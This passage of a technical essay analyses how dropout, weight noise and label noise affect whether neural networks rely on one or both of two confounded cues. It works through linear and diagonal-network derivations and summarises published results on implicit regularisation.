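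The rescaling does change one of their findings. Under ridge, reliance on the spurious part increases with its variance along its strongest direction, which they treat as a measure of how simple that part is. When they evened out this variation in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, reliance fell. Dropout removes the advantage a cue gets from individual pixels having high variance, but not the advantage it gets from many pixels varying together, as the three copies of shape did above.

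The equivalence with ridge fails under the logistic loss, so we can infer little from the ridge theorems about dropout in ordinary classifiers. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide model with a fixed random first layer and no penalty behaves like linear regression with a positive ridge penalty, so it can rely on the spurious part even without added regularization. They also observed that a two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on the boat and truck photographs still relied on the spurious part when the penalty was close to zero. In such a network, dropout would add to an existing reliance.

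*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows that when the test data differ from the training data, the best ridge strength can be negative, so that the penalty rewards large weights. Dropout can't do this in linear regression, because its penalty is scaled by q/p, which is never negative.

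## Dropout on hidden units

In the two-cue example, deleting an input removes a whole cue, so input dropout leads to an even split between confounded cues. Hidden-unit dropout removes less, because many units can carry the same cue. It encourages only redundancy between units, which a network can have even if all its units detect colour and none detect the other cue.

### The penalty on a hidden layer

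Suppose a layer of k hidden units sits between the two inputs and the output. Each unit has an incoming weight v1 from colour, an incoming weight v2 from shape and an outgoing weight u. If the units are linear, a unit's activation is

h = (v1·a1 + v2·a2)·y,

and the network's output is the sum of u·h over all the units. As with input dropout, the variances of the separate terms add up:

noise penalty = (q/p) × the sum over units of u² × (the mean of h²).

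The cues enter this formula only through the sum v1·a1 + v2·a2. If that sum is 1, a unit's activation on any given training example is the same whether it uses only colour, only shape or a mixture of the two, so the penalty is also the same.

The penalty does depend on how the units divide the output. If the total output in the label's direction is s, the sum of the squared shares is smallest when each unit supplies s/k, and the average loss is then

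(1 − s)² + (q/(pk))·s².

The loss is lowest at s = 1/(1 + q/(pk)), where it equals q/(q + pk), the same as for k identical inputs under input dropout. With 100 units and a drop rate of 0.1, q/(pk) is about 0.0011, so the output shrinks by about 0.1% and the remaining loss is about 0.0011.

The table compares five networks at this drop rate, each with the best total output for the number of units it uses. The last two columns give the results of neutralised-cue tests.

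| Network | Average loss with dropout | Output with shape removed | Output with colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, all reading colour | 0.0011 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 50 units reading colour, 50 reading shape | 0.0011 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 100 units, each reading both cues, 4 to 1 | 0.0011 | 0.799 | 0.200 |
| 1 unit reading colour | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 unit reading both cues equally | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

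The network whose hundred units all read colour has the lowest possible loss under dropout, but it fails completely when colour is missing. The network with a single unit reading both cues hedges perfectly between them, but its loss under dropout is about 90 times higher.

### What sets the split instead

The penalty is the same for every split, so the split depends on how gradient descent moves the weights. On any training example, the gradient for a unit's two incoming weights is the input pair (a1·y, a2·y) multiplied by a single number. Dropout changes that number, and makes it zero when it deletes the unit, but any changes to the two weights stay in the ratio a1 to a2.

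If the incoming weights start near zero, the split at any drop rate is therefore the same as in the noise-free benchmark, a1² to a2². If they start further from zero, training leaves unchanged any part of the starting weights that does not fit the ratio a1 to a2.

### When the cues sometimes disagree

Hidden-unit dropout also leaves the ratio between the cues alone when the data do favour one of them. Let f be the network's output on an example without noise. However the units divide f among themselves, the sum of their squared shares is at least f²/k, and it equals f²/k when every unit supplies f/k. Linear units can all do this, because each can copy the whole function at 1/k of its size. Writing κ for q/(pk), the best average loss for a given function is the mean over the data of

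(y − f)² + κ·f² = (1 + κ)·(f − y/(1 + κ))² + a term that does not involve f.

Minimising this means fitting the target y/(1 + κ) by ordinary least squares. The solution is the noise-free least-squares solution with every weight multiplied by 1/(1 + κ), so the ratio between the two cues' weights stays the same.

In the example where shape is right only 90% of the time, dropout at p = 1/2 on 100 hidden units gives contributions of 0.99 for colour and 0 for shape, compared with 0.40 and 0.24 under input dropout. When the cues disagree, the output is 0.99, compared with 0.17 under input dropout.

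The same holds for P8, where a tiny amount of input dropout was enough to override the majority vote. A linear network with hidden-unit dropout keeps the vote and shrinks it only slightly. So in linear networks, hidden-unit dropout doesn't produce the hedging that input dropout does, but it also avoids input dropout's drawbacks.

### Equal units and low rank

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed this penalty for linear networks with one hidden layer and any number of outputs. They assumed uncorrelated inputs with unit variance. The mean square of a unit's activation is then the squared length of its incoming weight vector, so the penalty is q/p times the sum over hidden units of the squared product of the lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors. They proved that this product is the same for all units at every global minimum. They write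 that dropout favours hidden nodes "with limited overall influence rather than a few important ones".

The assumption rules out confounded cues, which are perfectly correlated. A unit receiving a colour input of size 2 needs half the incoming weight of a unit receiving a shape input of size 1 to produce the same activation. Dropout's effect depends on the activations, so for confounded cues the units' activation sizes become equal, but the lengths of their weight vectors don't necessarily.

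Mianjy and colleagues show that for any linear network of this type, some network with equalised hidden units computes exactly the same function. Their proof uses the fact that rotating the hidden units, and applying the matching rotation to the outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. Rotations can shift size from strong units to weak ones until all are equal. A network that follows colour in a conflict test can therefore be fully equalised and still give the same answers.

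They also checked that training reaches these solutions. They trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, at drop rates of about 9%, 33% and 50%, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The differences between units shrank towards zero, faster at higher drop rates.

With several outputs, dropout also favours low rank, so the network's outputs vary along fewer independent directions. The best solution subtracts the same amount from the strength of each direction and removes any direction whose strength would fall below zero. With one output there is only one direction, and the subtraction is equivalent to multiplying its strength by the factor 1/(1 + κ) derived above.

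In a narrow network, dropout can greatly reduce the use of a weaker cue. Suppose colour and shape are uncorrelated, one output should equal colour, and a second output should equal 0.2 times shape. With 10 hidden units and a drop rate of 0.5, the best network has strengths of 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for shape, so colour loses a tenth of its strength and shape loses half. If the second output should equal less than 0.09 times shape, the network would not use shape at all. With 100 units and a drop rate of 0.1, that cutoff falls to 0.0011, so the effect would rarely matter.

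These two outputs need different cues. When several outputs instead represent the classes of a single confounded label, the penalty again depends only on the activations, so for the same activations it is the same whether the network separates the classes by colour or by shape.

### Nonlinear units

The penalty formula still holds for networks with nonlinear units, as long as they have one hidden layer and a squared loss. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025), each unit's penalty is proportional to the sum of its squared outputs over the training set.

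More generally, if two networks have the same activations in their first hidden layer on every training example, and the same weights after that layer, hidden-unit dropout gives them the same average loss. This holds for any loss function and any depth, because the inputs affect the rest of the network only through the first hidden layer. In the two-cue example, a nonlinear unit can therefore switch from colour to shape without changing the average loss, as long as its activation stays the same on every training example.

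A rectified linear unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, so it cannot raise the network's output for one label and lower it for the other. Some units have to respond to y = +1 and others to y = −1. If 50 of the 100 units respond to each label, only 50 are active on any example, which raises the best loss at a drop rate of 0.1 from 0.0011 to 0.0022. The loss is still the same for colour as for shape.

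Real images are a harder case because the network cannot simply exchange one cue for the other. Colour is available almost directly from the pixels, while shape may require several layers to combine edges into an outline. Suppose the shape signal needs both of two particular units in the layer below, and the colour signal needs only one. Dropout at p = 0.5 then leaves the shape signal intact on 25% of steps and the colour signal on 50%. The network can protect the shape signal by copying it, but that uses more units. Hidden-unit dropout could therefore add to simplicity bias, though this argument ignores other ways the network might adapt.

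### Units that each read one cue

Hidden-unit dropout does affect the split if each unit can read only one cue. This could happen if picture and sound enter through separate sets of units, or if training leaves the first layer fixed. The penalty is then smallest when all units contribute equally, so the split follows the number of units that read each cue. If 60 units read colour and 40 read shape, the best split is 60 to 40. With one unit for each cue, the hidden units behave exactly like the two inputs, so the split is even, as with input dropout.

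Dropout gives only a small incentive to use both cues when there are many units. With 50 units for each cue and a drop rate of 0.1, using only the colour units gives a loss of 0.0022, and using all 100 gives 0.0011. The incentive also acts slowly. If only the outgoing weights are trainable and all the units have equal activations, gradient descent on the average loss corrects the total output about 900 times faster than it evens out differences between the weights.

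If the incoming weights are also trainable, dropout no longer favours shape. A shape unit can gradually turn into a colour unit while still supplying its share of the output, so the loss stays at 0.0011 throughout. Redundancy between units lowers the loss equally whichever cue they respond to.

### Wide layers

In the formula 1/(1 + q/(pk)), the penalty's effect disappears as the layer gets wider, unless the keep probability falls so that pk, the average number of surviving units, stays bounded. Chizat and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for gradient descent with dropout in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, where the learning rate and keep probability change with the width n. As n goes to infinity, the penalty persists only if the learning rate and keep probability both shrink at least roughly in proportion to 1/n. They call such learning rates impractical because training would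 take too long, and suggest adding the penalty directly to the loss to get its effect.

At more usual learning rates, dropout in a very wide network is equivalent to computing the ordinary gradient with all units present, then updating only a random subset of the units, with larger steps to compensate. This can affect which solution training reaches in a nonlinear network. In the linear two-cue example, it doesn't change the split between the cues, because each updated unit still changes its incoming weights in the ratio a1 to a2.

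Chizat and colleagues tested variants of dropout on a network with 4,000 rectified linear units, trained to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits. Deleting units only in the backward pass, where training computes the gradients, performed almost as well as standard dropout, which deletes the same units in both passes. Adding separate random deletions in the forward pass, where the network computes its output, gave no further improvement and sometimes made performance worse. The penalty comes from using the same deletions in both passes, so most of dropout's benefit on this task seems to have come from something else. The theorems assume a squared loss and bounded activations, neither of which holds in this experiment, and a single small task is weak evidence about networks with many layers.

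### Less correlated errors between units

Hinton and colleagues argued that dropout makes units less dependent on one another. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) found a similar effect in a network they could analyse exactly. They trained a student network on labels generated by a small fixed teacher network, with random errors added, using a fresh example at each step. Both networks had one nonlinear hidden layer, and the student's output weights were fixed.

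In the main example, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit's incoming weights consist of a signal, which points in the teacher's direction, and a remainder that comes from fitting noise. Without dropout, both student units learn from the same examples, so their remainders are similar and do not cancel when the network adds the two units. With a keep probability of 0.68, each unit sometimes learned alone. The remainders were less correlated and the error on new data was substantially lower, although each unit was less well aligned with the teacher than without dropout.

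Their formulas for the start of training imply that the correlation between two units' remainders equals the keep probability, so at p = 0.5 it would be half its value without dropout. The signal part is the same in both units. Dropout makes the units' errors more independent, but both still learn the one direction that predicts the label.

The benefit of dropout depends on label noise and the learning rate. The best drop rate rises with label noise. Early in training, no dropout is best if the learning rate is also chosen optimally.

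Mori and Mignacco also studied teachers with several hidden units. Without dropout, each student unit eventually specialises in one of the teacher's directions. In the case they analysed, with as many student units as teacher units and a small learning rate, specialisation never happens if the keep probability is below a critical value. Each student unit instead stays equally aligned with all the teacher's directions. The labels depend on every one of those directions, so a unit that mixes them is not hedging between redundant cues.

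### Redundant codes and fewer features

Several studies have measured how dropout changes what hidden layers represent. None trained a network on two cues that were each sufficient for the task, so they give only indirect evidence about whether dropout makes a network use both.

The clearest measurement of redundancy comes from Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on two small logic tasks, at drop rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In the COPY task, the answer is the first of two input bits and the second is irrelevant. In the XOR task, the answer is whether the two bits differ, so the network needs both. They classified the information that units carry as redundant if several units each carry it separately, unique if only one unit carries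 it, and synergistic if it is available only from units taken together.

Redundancy in the hidden layers rose with the drop rate on both tasks. In the COPY task, which requires only one input bit, the units became more redundant while all depending on that bit. At the same time, the networks took less information from the irrelevant bit. Proca and colleagues suggest that dropout makes irrelevant information riskier to carry, because deleting a unit that normally limits its effect could disturb the answer.

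Unlike the irrelevant bit, a confounded cue predicts the answer. Dropout would remove the second cue if it removes whatever information the network can do without, but might leave it if it removes only information unrelated to the answer. The COPY task can't distinguish these possibilities. A simple test would be to make the second bit a copy of the first.

Proca and colleagues also deleted units permanently after training. Dropout made the COPY networks more robust, and they maintained their performance until more than half of their units were deleted. The XOR networks remained sensitive to losing their most synergistic units even with dropout. This fits the concern that a cue depending on combinations of units is harder to protect than one a single unit can carry.

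Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, explain the redundancy by treating a layer as a noisy communication channel. If each of N layers loses a fraction q of its units, a code with no redundancy preserves a fraction (1 − q)^N of the original capacity. An error-correcting code preserves a fraction 1 − q, however many layers there are. With a drop rate of 20% and five layers, these fractions are 33% and 80%. Marshall and Kirchner argue that error-correcting codes spread each feature over many units, which makes units polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features.

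They tested the redundancy part of this argument more directly than the polysemantic part, since they didn't count how many units responded to several features. They trained an image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, with different amounts of dropout and measured how the variation in its activations was divided among independent directions. At higher drop rates, the variation was generally concentrated in fewer directions, which they take as a sign of a more redundant code. This resembles the low rank that Mianjy and colleagues derived for linear networks, but activations confined to a few directions could still contain one cue or both.

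### Whether redundancy leaves room for a second cue

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* suggests that redundancy leaves less room for other features. Its experiment used networks with 16 to 128 hidden units and drop rates from 0 to 0.9. Each network learned three tasks, and the answer to each depended on whether the number of ones among four input bits was odd or even.

To count features, the experimenters trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into components, only a few of which are active at a time. They based the count on how evenly the total activation was spread over the components. If it is spread equally over 20 components, the count is 20. If a few components dominate, the count is lower. The count depends on the sparse autoencoder's settings, so it is more reliable for comparing networks than as an absolute number.

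As the drop rate rose, both accuracy and the number of features fell. The networks may therefore have lost features they needed, so the result is a poor guide to what happens to a redundant feature. The paper calls the analysis preliminary. Still, if a layer has to lose a feature, a second sufficient cue is a likely one, because losing it does not hurt performance on the training data.

*Superposition and Dropout*, an informal study from a research event called Alignment Jam, found a similar pattern in much simpler networks. Its autoencoders had to compress several artificial features into fewer hidden units. With five rarely active features and two hidden units, the network without dropout represented all five by letting them overlap, but the network with dropout never represented all five. Slower learning doesn't fully explain the difference, because a network without dropout still represented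 more features when its training was stopped at the same level of performance.

In one exception, when features were often active and differed in importance, dropout led the network to represent the less important ones weakly instead of leaving them out. That is closer to hedging, but these networks had to reconstruct every feature, so leaving one out always raised the loss, whereas ignoring a second confounded cue may not.

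In the linear two-cue example, a second cue requires no extra units, because each unit can respond to both cues. The cues can compete for units only if the harder cue needs units of its own, as shape in a photograph probably does. That competition should be stronger in narrower layers and at higher drop rates.

### Backup components in language models

Marshall and Kirchner found some redundancy in the early and late layers of an image network trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. The question is more complicated in a large language model, which contains many components that could do the same job. A backup component takes over a function when another component is removed.

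A commenter on *Superposition and Dropout* guessed that dropout reduces the overlap of features within a component but creates redundancy between components, so that if a computation fails in one place, it still happens in another. *Superposition and Dropout* studied only small autoencoders, and its author replied that they had not yet explored transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A direct test would train two language models that differ only in dropout, remove the same components from each, and compare how well the remaining components compensate.

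Even if the model trained with dropout recovered better from losing components, its backup components might rely on the same cue as the ones they replace. A second attention head that looks up the same word helps if the first head is removed, but not if the word is. Removing components therefore tests redundancy between units. Testing whether the model can use another cue requires changing the input, as in a neutralised-cue test.

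## Noise on the weights and noise on the labels

The effect of dropout depends on which cue the deleted inputs or units carry. Noise on the weights and noise on the labels delete nothing, and their effect depends on how much the output changes when the weights change slightly. This sensitivity may be higher or lower in a network that uses one cue than in one that uses both. In the two-cue example, the result depends on the number of layers, the sizes of the cues and whether each cue has its own weights.

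### Weight noise in the linear model

Additive weight noise adds an independent random number, with mean zero and variance s², to each weight. If ε1 and ε2 are these numbers, the output changes by (ε1·a1 + ε2·a2)·y, so the noise penalty is s²(a1² + a2²). This penalty does not depend on the contributions c1 and c2, so it is the same for a colour-only model, a shape-only model and every mixture. Under the logistic loss, the penalty is also the same at every split between the cues, because the noise in the output has the same distribution. Training from zero weights still ends at the noise-free benchmark.

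Multiplicative weight noise is proportional to the weight, so w1 becomes w1·(1 + ε1). The output then changes by (ε1·c1 + ε2·c2)·y, and the penalty is s²(c1² + c2²), which is the input-dropout penalty with s² in place of q/p. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to a keep probability of 1/2, and a standard deviation of 1/3 to 0.9. Multiplicative noise therefore favours an even split whatever the cues' sizes. The two penalties match for the squared loss because it depends on the noise only through its mean and variance.

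### Sensitivity to the weights

In a network with several layers the weights multiply one another, so the effect of disturbing one weight depends on the others. The sensitivity of the output to a weight is the change in the output per unit of change in that weight, for a very small change. With small additive noise, the average squared loss is approximately

(y − f)² + s²·S,

where S is the sum of the squared sensitivities over all the weights. A further term is proportional to the remaining error and vanishes once the network fits the data. In the linear model the two sensitivities have sizes a1 and a2, whatever the weights are, which is why S could not favour any split.

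A second layer changes this. Suppose each cue has its own pathway, a chain of weights that carries only that cue to the output:

f = (u1·v1·a1 + u2·v2·a2)·y.

The output's sensitivity to u1 is a1·v1, and its sensitivity to v1 is a1·u1. For a given contribution c1 = u1·v1·a1, the sum of the squared sensitivities is smallest when u1 and v1 are equal, where it is 2·a1·c1. Adding the corresponding minimum for the shape pathway gives S = 2(a1·c1 + a2·c2).

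For pathways with L layers, the same calculation gives

S = L·(c1^(2−2/L)·a1^(2/L) + c2^(2−2/L)·a2^(2/L)).

This formula and the pathway figures that follow from it are direct calculations, not published results. They assume that both contributions are positive.

With two layers, the exponent on each contribution is 1, so S grows in proportion to the contribution. If the cues are equally large, every split has the same S. If they differ in size, S is lowest when the network uses only the smaller cue. With three layers, the exponent is 4/3, so S grows faster than the contribution, and using both cues lowers it. For two cues of size 1, the sum in the brackets is 0.79 for an even split and 1 for a single cue. As the number of layers grows, the exponent approaches 2. The sum for an even split then approaches 0.5, while the sum for a single cue stays at 1, which are the values for input dropout.

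The table gives colour's share of the output at the lowest S.

| Layers in each pathway | Colour and shape equally large | Colour twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No preference | No preference |
| 2 | No preference | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

The second column of shares reverses the pattern from ordinary training. In the linear model without noise, a colour cue twice as large as the shape cue ends up with 0.8 of the output. In three-layer pathways with weight noise, it ends up with 0.2. Unlike weight decay, additive weight noise favours the smaller cue, because a larger input amplifies any disturbance of its weights.

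The preference can be strong. When the weights in each two-layer pathway are equal, the average loss is exactly (1 − c1 − c2)² + 2s²(a1·c1 + a2·c2) plus a constant. With s = 0.1 and colour twice as large as shape, the loss is 0.040 above the constant for the best colour-only network and 0.020 above it for the best shape-only network.

### Layers that mix the cues

The preference for one split over another comes entirely from the separate pathways. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every hidden unit receives both cues. Write h for a linear unit's activation and u for its outgoing weight. The output's sensitivity to u is h, and its sensitivities to the unit's two incoming weights are u·a1 and u·a2. So

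S = the sum over units of h² + u²·(a1² + a2²).

This formula is the same whether the activation comes from colour or from shape. Additive noise on the incoming weights disturbs a unit's input by ε1·a1 + ε2·a2, which doesn't depend on the weights themselves. As with hidden-unit dropout, the average loss therefore depends on the first layer's activations and not on which cue produced them. This also holds for larger noise, other losses, deeper networks and nonlinear units.

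With multiplicative noise in a fully connected layer, the penalty depends on how the weight is split between the cues, because the size of the noise depends on each incoming weight. The effect is small in a wide network. With 100 linear units and a noise variance of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0021 if all the units read only colour and about 0.0016 if every unit reads both cues equally. It is also about 0.0021 if half the units read colour and the other half read shape. The penalty is lower when each unit mixes the cues, but not when the network uses both cues by dividing them between specialised units.

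A network that recognises photographs does not have cleanly separate pathways for colour and shape, and it can't swap one cue for the other while keeping its activations the same, so neither calculation shows which cue weight noise would favour in it. A network that processes pictures and sound in separate layers is much closer to the pathway case.

### How label noise moves a network that already fits

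Fresh label noise acts through how it moves the weights, not through the average loss. A network with two weights is enough to show how.

Suppose one cue of size 1 passes through two layers with weights u and v, so that f = u·v·y. The network fits whenever u·v = 1, for example at u = 2 and v = 0.5, or at u = v = 1. A gradient step adds k·v to u and k·u to v, where k is twice the learning rate times the current error, measured in the direction of the label. The step therefore multiplies u² − v² by 1 − k².

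The factor 1 − k² is below 1 whether the error is positive or negative, so every step with a nonzero error makes the two weights slightly more equal. Without label noise, the error is zero once the network fits, and a network that reaches u = 2 and v = 0.5 stays there. With label errors of ±0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, k is about ±0.01, so the difference shrinks by about 0.01% per step and halves about every 6,900 steps. The ordinary gradient keeps u·v close to 1, so the network ends near u = v = 1, and S falls from 4.25 to about 2.

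Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, explain why the same thing happens in networks of any depth and width with smooth units. Each label error pushes the weights in the direction that changes the output on that example. The loss then pulls them back because the output is now wrong. Both the pushes and the pull are stronger in directions that affect the output more, so the weights end up fluctuating by about the same amount in all of these directions.

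The fluctuations average to zero, but their effect on the next gradient does not, because the sensitivities depend on the weights. The average effect is a small push towards lower S. The loss gradient outweighs this push in directions that change the output, but nothing opposes it in directions that leave every output unchanged, so there it accumulates over thousands of steps.

The drift's speed is about that of ordinary learning multiplied by the learning rate. In an experiment by Blanc and colleagues on recovering a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements, training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without the noise, but with it fell to zero over a period that grew with the inverse square of the learning rate.

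They proved that weights which fit the training data stay roughly where they are if S has no slope along the directions that preserve the fit, and otherwise drift away while S falls. The theorem applies only near a given solution and guarantees only a tiny movement. Damian and colleagues extended it to large movements, proving that training comes close to a stationary point (a place with no slope) of the loss plus λ·R, where λ is the learning rate times the variance of the label noise, divided by the batch size. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures over all the weights.

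At a perfect fit, the trace is proportional to S averaged over the training examples, so label noise and small weight noise favour the same solutions. Weight noise changes the loss itself, so its effect remains however far the learning rate is reduced. Label noise works only through the slow drift, which stops when the learning rate is lowered to near zero at the end of training. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) derives the same quantity, the average squared gradient of the output, for label noise without assuming anything about the network's structure.

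A linear model has no drift, because its sensitivities never change. Blanc and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that the effect is also absent in networks of rectified linear units with a single trainable layer.

Damian and colleagues tested the drift on an 18-layer image classifier, starting from two poor solutions. They reached one by training on all the images at once, which gave 76% accuracy on test images, and the other by making the network memorise random labels before training it on the true ones, which gave 48%. Both fitted the training data perfectly, so ordinary training would have left them unchanged. With 20% of the labels flipped afresh during training, the first network reached the accuracy of a normally trained one and the second came within one percentage point of it. Accuracy rose as the trace fell. These results don't show which cues the network used, however,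 because the test images came from the same source as the training images.

Label flipping also gives the logistic loss a finite best output, which it lacks otherwise when the cues are confounded. Damian and colleagues show that if training flips each label with probability p, the best output is ln((1 − p)/p) in the label's direction, or about 1.39 at p = 0.2. The cues' total contribution then has a fixed target, as it does under the squared loss, and the drift can change how that total is split between them.

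### Which cue the drift favours

With two-layer pathways, the drift moves the network from relying on one cue to relying on the other. Suppose colour is twice as large as shape and all four weights start at 0.1. Without label noise, training ends with colour contributing 0.93 and shape 0.07. The network relies more heavily on colour than the linear model, which ends at 0.8 and 0.2, because each weight's step is proportional to the other weight in its pathway, so the contribution that grows faster keeps accelerating.

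Label errors then change the two contributions by different amounts. In a balanced pathway, a step multiplies both weights by 1 + k, where k is proportional to the cue's size. An error in one direction followed by an equal error in the other multiplies each weight by (1 + k)(1 − k), which is slightly less than 1. With label errors of ±0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, k is 0.02 for colour and 0.01 for shape, so one such pair lowers colour's contribution by 0.08% and shape's by 0.02%. The output is now slightly too small, and the ordinary gradient raises it again. This correction is also proportional to the cue's size, so if it restores shape's 0.02%, it raises colour by only 0.04%, leaving colour 0.04% lower than before.

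The loss from noise grows with the square of a cue's size, while the repair grows only in proportion to its size. At these settings, the two cues contribute equally after about 23,000 steps, and colour supplies only 1% of the output after about 49,000. The network makes substantial use of both cues only while it shifts from relying mostly on colour to relying mostly on the other cue, so the final split depends on when training stops.

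If colour and shape are equally large, they lose and regain the same proportion at each step, so the ratio between them stays where the starting weights set it. This is the tie that the formula for S gives. With three layers per pathway, the drift favours sharing. Colour's share is 0.2 if colour is twice as large as shape, and 0.5 if they are equally large.

A pathway whose weights are all exactly zero never changes, because each weight's gradient is a multiple of the other weights. A colour-only network whose shape weights are all zero is therefore also a stationary point, even though S would fall if the network moved towards shape. The theorem by Damian and colleagues guarantees only convergence to some stationary point, which could be this one. In practice the weights start slightly away from zero, and the drift towards shape takes longer the closer shape's weights are to zero.

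Label noise does not favor any particular split between the two cues in a fully connected layer. Like hidden-unit dropout, a label error changes the size of the gradient on a unit's incoming weights but not the ratio between the parts for the two cues. When the weights start near zero, the split is again the same as without noise.

One of Blanc and colleagues' theorems is consistent with this. It covers a two-layer network of tanh units trained on a single example. Tanh is smooth, and negating its input negates its output, so the two-cue example amounts to a single example for such a network. At a solution where the drift stops, each unit has one of at most two combinations of activation and outgoing weight, or contributes nothing. The theorem restricts the activations but not how the incoming weights divide them between colour and shape.

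Starting weights matter more when they are large. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) studies a fully connected linear network that starts in the lazy regime, in which ordinary training fits the data while barely moving the weights. Label noise first shrinks the weights until the network enters the rich regime, where the weights change substantially and the network can learn features. In the two-cue example, the part of the incoming weights that doesn't fit the ratio a1 to a2 never changes, but its effect on the output shrinks along with the outgoing weights. Label noise brings the split closer to the benchmark, which still favours the larger cue.

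*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) also argues that theories limited to the lazy regime cannot describe how a network learns features from noisy labels. It finds two distinct stages of training outside that regime.

In nonlinear networks, the drift may also favour simple solutions. For two-layer rectified linear networks with one-dimensional input, Blanc and colleagues proved that the drift keeps reducing S until the learned curve switches between bending upwards and downwards as few times as the data allow. If using shape takes a more complicated function than using colour, this would favour colour and strengthen simplicity bias. But the result covers only one-dimensional inputs, and they write that it isn't clear what "simple" should mean for inputs with more dimensions.

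### Sparse solutions in diagonal networks

Networks with one pathway per input are studied under the name "diagonal linear networks". They compute a linear function, but each input's coefficient is the product of two weights or the square of one. Most results concern sparse solutions, which give a nonzero coefficient to only a few inputs.

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, studied data with many more inputs than training examples, where only a few inputs determined the label. Many sets of coefficients besides the true one fitted the examples. They proved that training with label noise and a suitable learning-rate schedule recovers the true coefficients with high probability, even from very large starting weights. Without noise, training from such weights finds a dense solution that predicts poorly.

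Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction did not help. HaoChen and colleagues proved that when there are at most a third as many examples as inputs, training with such noise never settles into a stable distribution, even if all the true coefficients are zero. Their explanation is that label noise pushes each weight in proportion to its current size, so the pushes weaken as an unneeded weight shrinks, and the weight tends to stay small. Noise that does not depend on the size of the weights has no such effect.

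HaoChen and colleagues added their Gaussian noise to the updates, so it stayed in the weights, whereas the weight noise described above disturbs the weights only during the gradient computation. In the linear two-cue example, noise added to the updates makes the split drift randomly along the line c1 + c2 = 1, with no tendency to return. HaoChen and colleagues' negative result therefore isn't evidence against weight noise, which for two-layer pathways changes the loss in the same direction as label noise.

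They also compared Gaussian noise with label noise on a large image classifier trained with large batches. Gaussian noise at its best setting lowered the validation error by about 2 percentage points. Label noise lowered it by about 15, which matched the error from training with small batches.

Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, identified the exact solution for this type of network by showing that a continuous-time model of label noise training behaves like a weighted Lasso. The Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Here, each coefficient's penalty is proportional to the average square of its input. The coefficients outside the solution decay exponentially to zero, and the others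 fluctuate around their values, by a smaller amount when the noise is weaker. If the noise is too strong, every coefficient goes to zero and the network's output no longer depends on any input.

The simulation used 40 examples with 100 inputs each, and only 4 of the inputs mattered. Gradient descent found those 4 only with label noise, whether each step used all the examples or randomly chosen ones.

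These results confirm the two-layer calculation for confounded cues. In the weighted Lasso, colour's penalty is a1² times its coefficient, c1/a1, which gives a1·c1, the same term as in S. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues also work through a case with one training example and two inputs, which is effectively the two-cue example. When both inputs are positive, the solution keeps the smaller one. When they are equal, no solution meets the condition for being the unique answer, and they exclude this case as pathological. Scaling colour and shape to the same size, a common way to prepare data, produces exactly this excluded case.

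The other studies scale their inputs equally, which hides the preference for small inputs. HaoChen and colleagues draw every input from the same distribution with variance 1, so the weights in the Lasso penalty are all about equal and label noise favours using fewer inputs. Their inputs are also independent, so enough examples make it possible to identify which ones matter, and recovering the sparse truth is a clear success. When two cues are confounded, there is no sparse truth to recover, and the same preference for fewer inputs leads the network to rely on one cue.

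The two kinds of sparsity that coincide in those experiments differ when the cues have unequal sizes, though a sparse solution of either kind uses a single cue. Training a diagonal network from very small weights without noise leads to the lowest unweighted sum of coefficients, c1/a1 + c2/a2, which favours the larger cue. Label noise leads to the lowest weighted sum, a1·c1 + a2·c2, which favours the smaller one. This is why the drift in the earlier example had to move the network away from the cue it had learned in ordinary training.

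With two-layer pathways, duplicating a cue has less effect under label noise than under input dropout. If shape occupies nine inputs and colour one, all equally large, the weighted Lasso penalty is the same however the output is divided among the ten, so label noise doesn't push the network toward any particular division. With three-layer pathways, the penalty is lowest when all ten inputs contribute equally, so shape supplies 90% of the output, as it does under input dropout.

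Ordinary training is already noisy, because each step uses a random batch of examples. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed that this noise makes a diagonal network behave as though it had started from smaller weights, which leads to a sparser solution. The effect is larger when the loss falls more slowly, and it ends when the loss reaches zero. This effect doesn't arise in the exact two-cue example, because every training example gives the same gradient, so the choice of batch makes no difference.

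### Wrong labels that stay fixed

Once a network has memorised the wrong labels in a dataset, its error on every example is zero, so the pushes on its weights stop and the drift stops too.

The effect of label noise depends on whether the network can fit the wrong labels, not on whether they change from step to step. Blanc and colleagues point out that drawing fresh label noise at each step is equivalent to ordinary training on a dataset that contains each example twice, once with its label raised and once with it lowered by the same amount. These labels are fixed, but no network can fit both copies, so random sampling of the examples supplies the noise.

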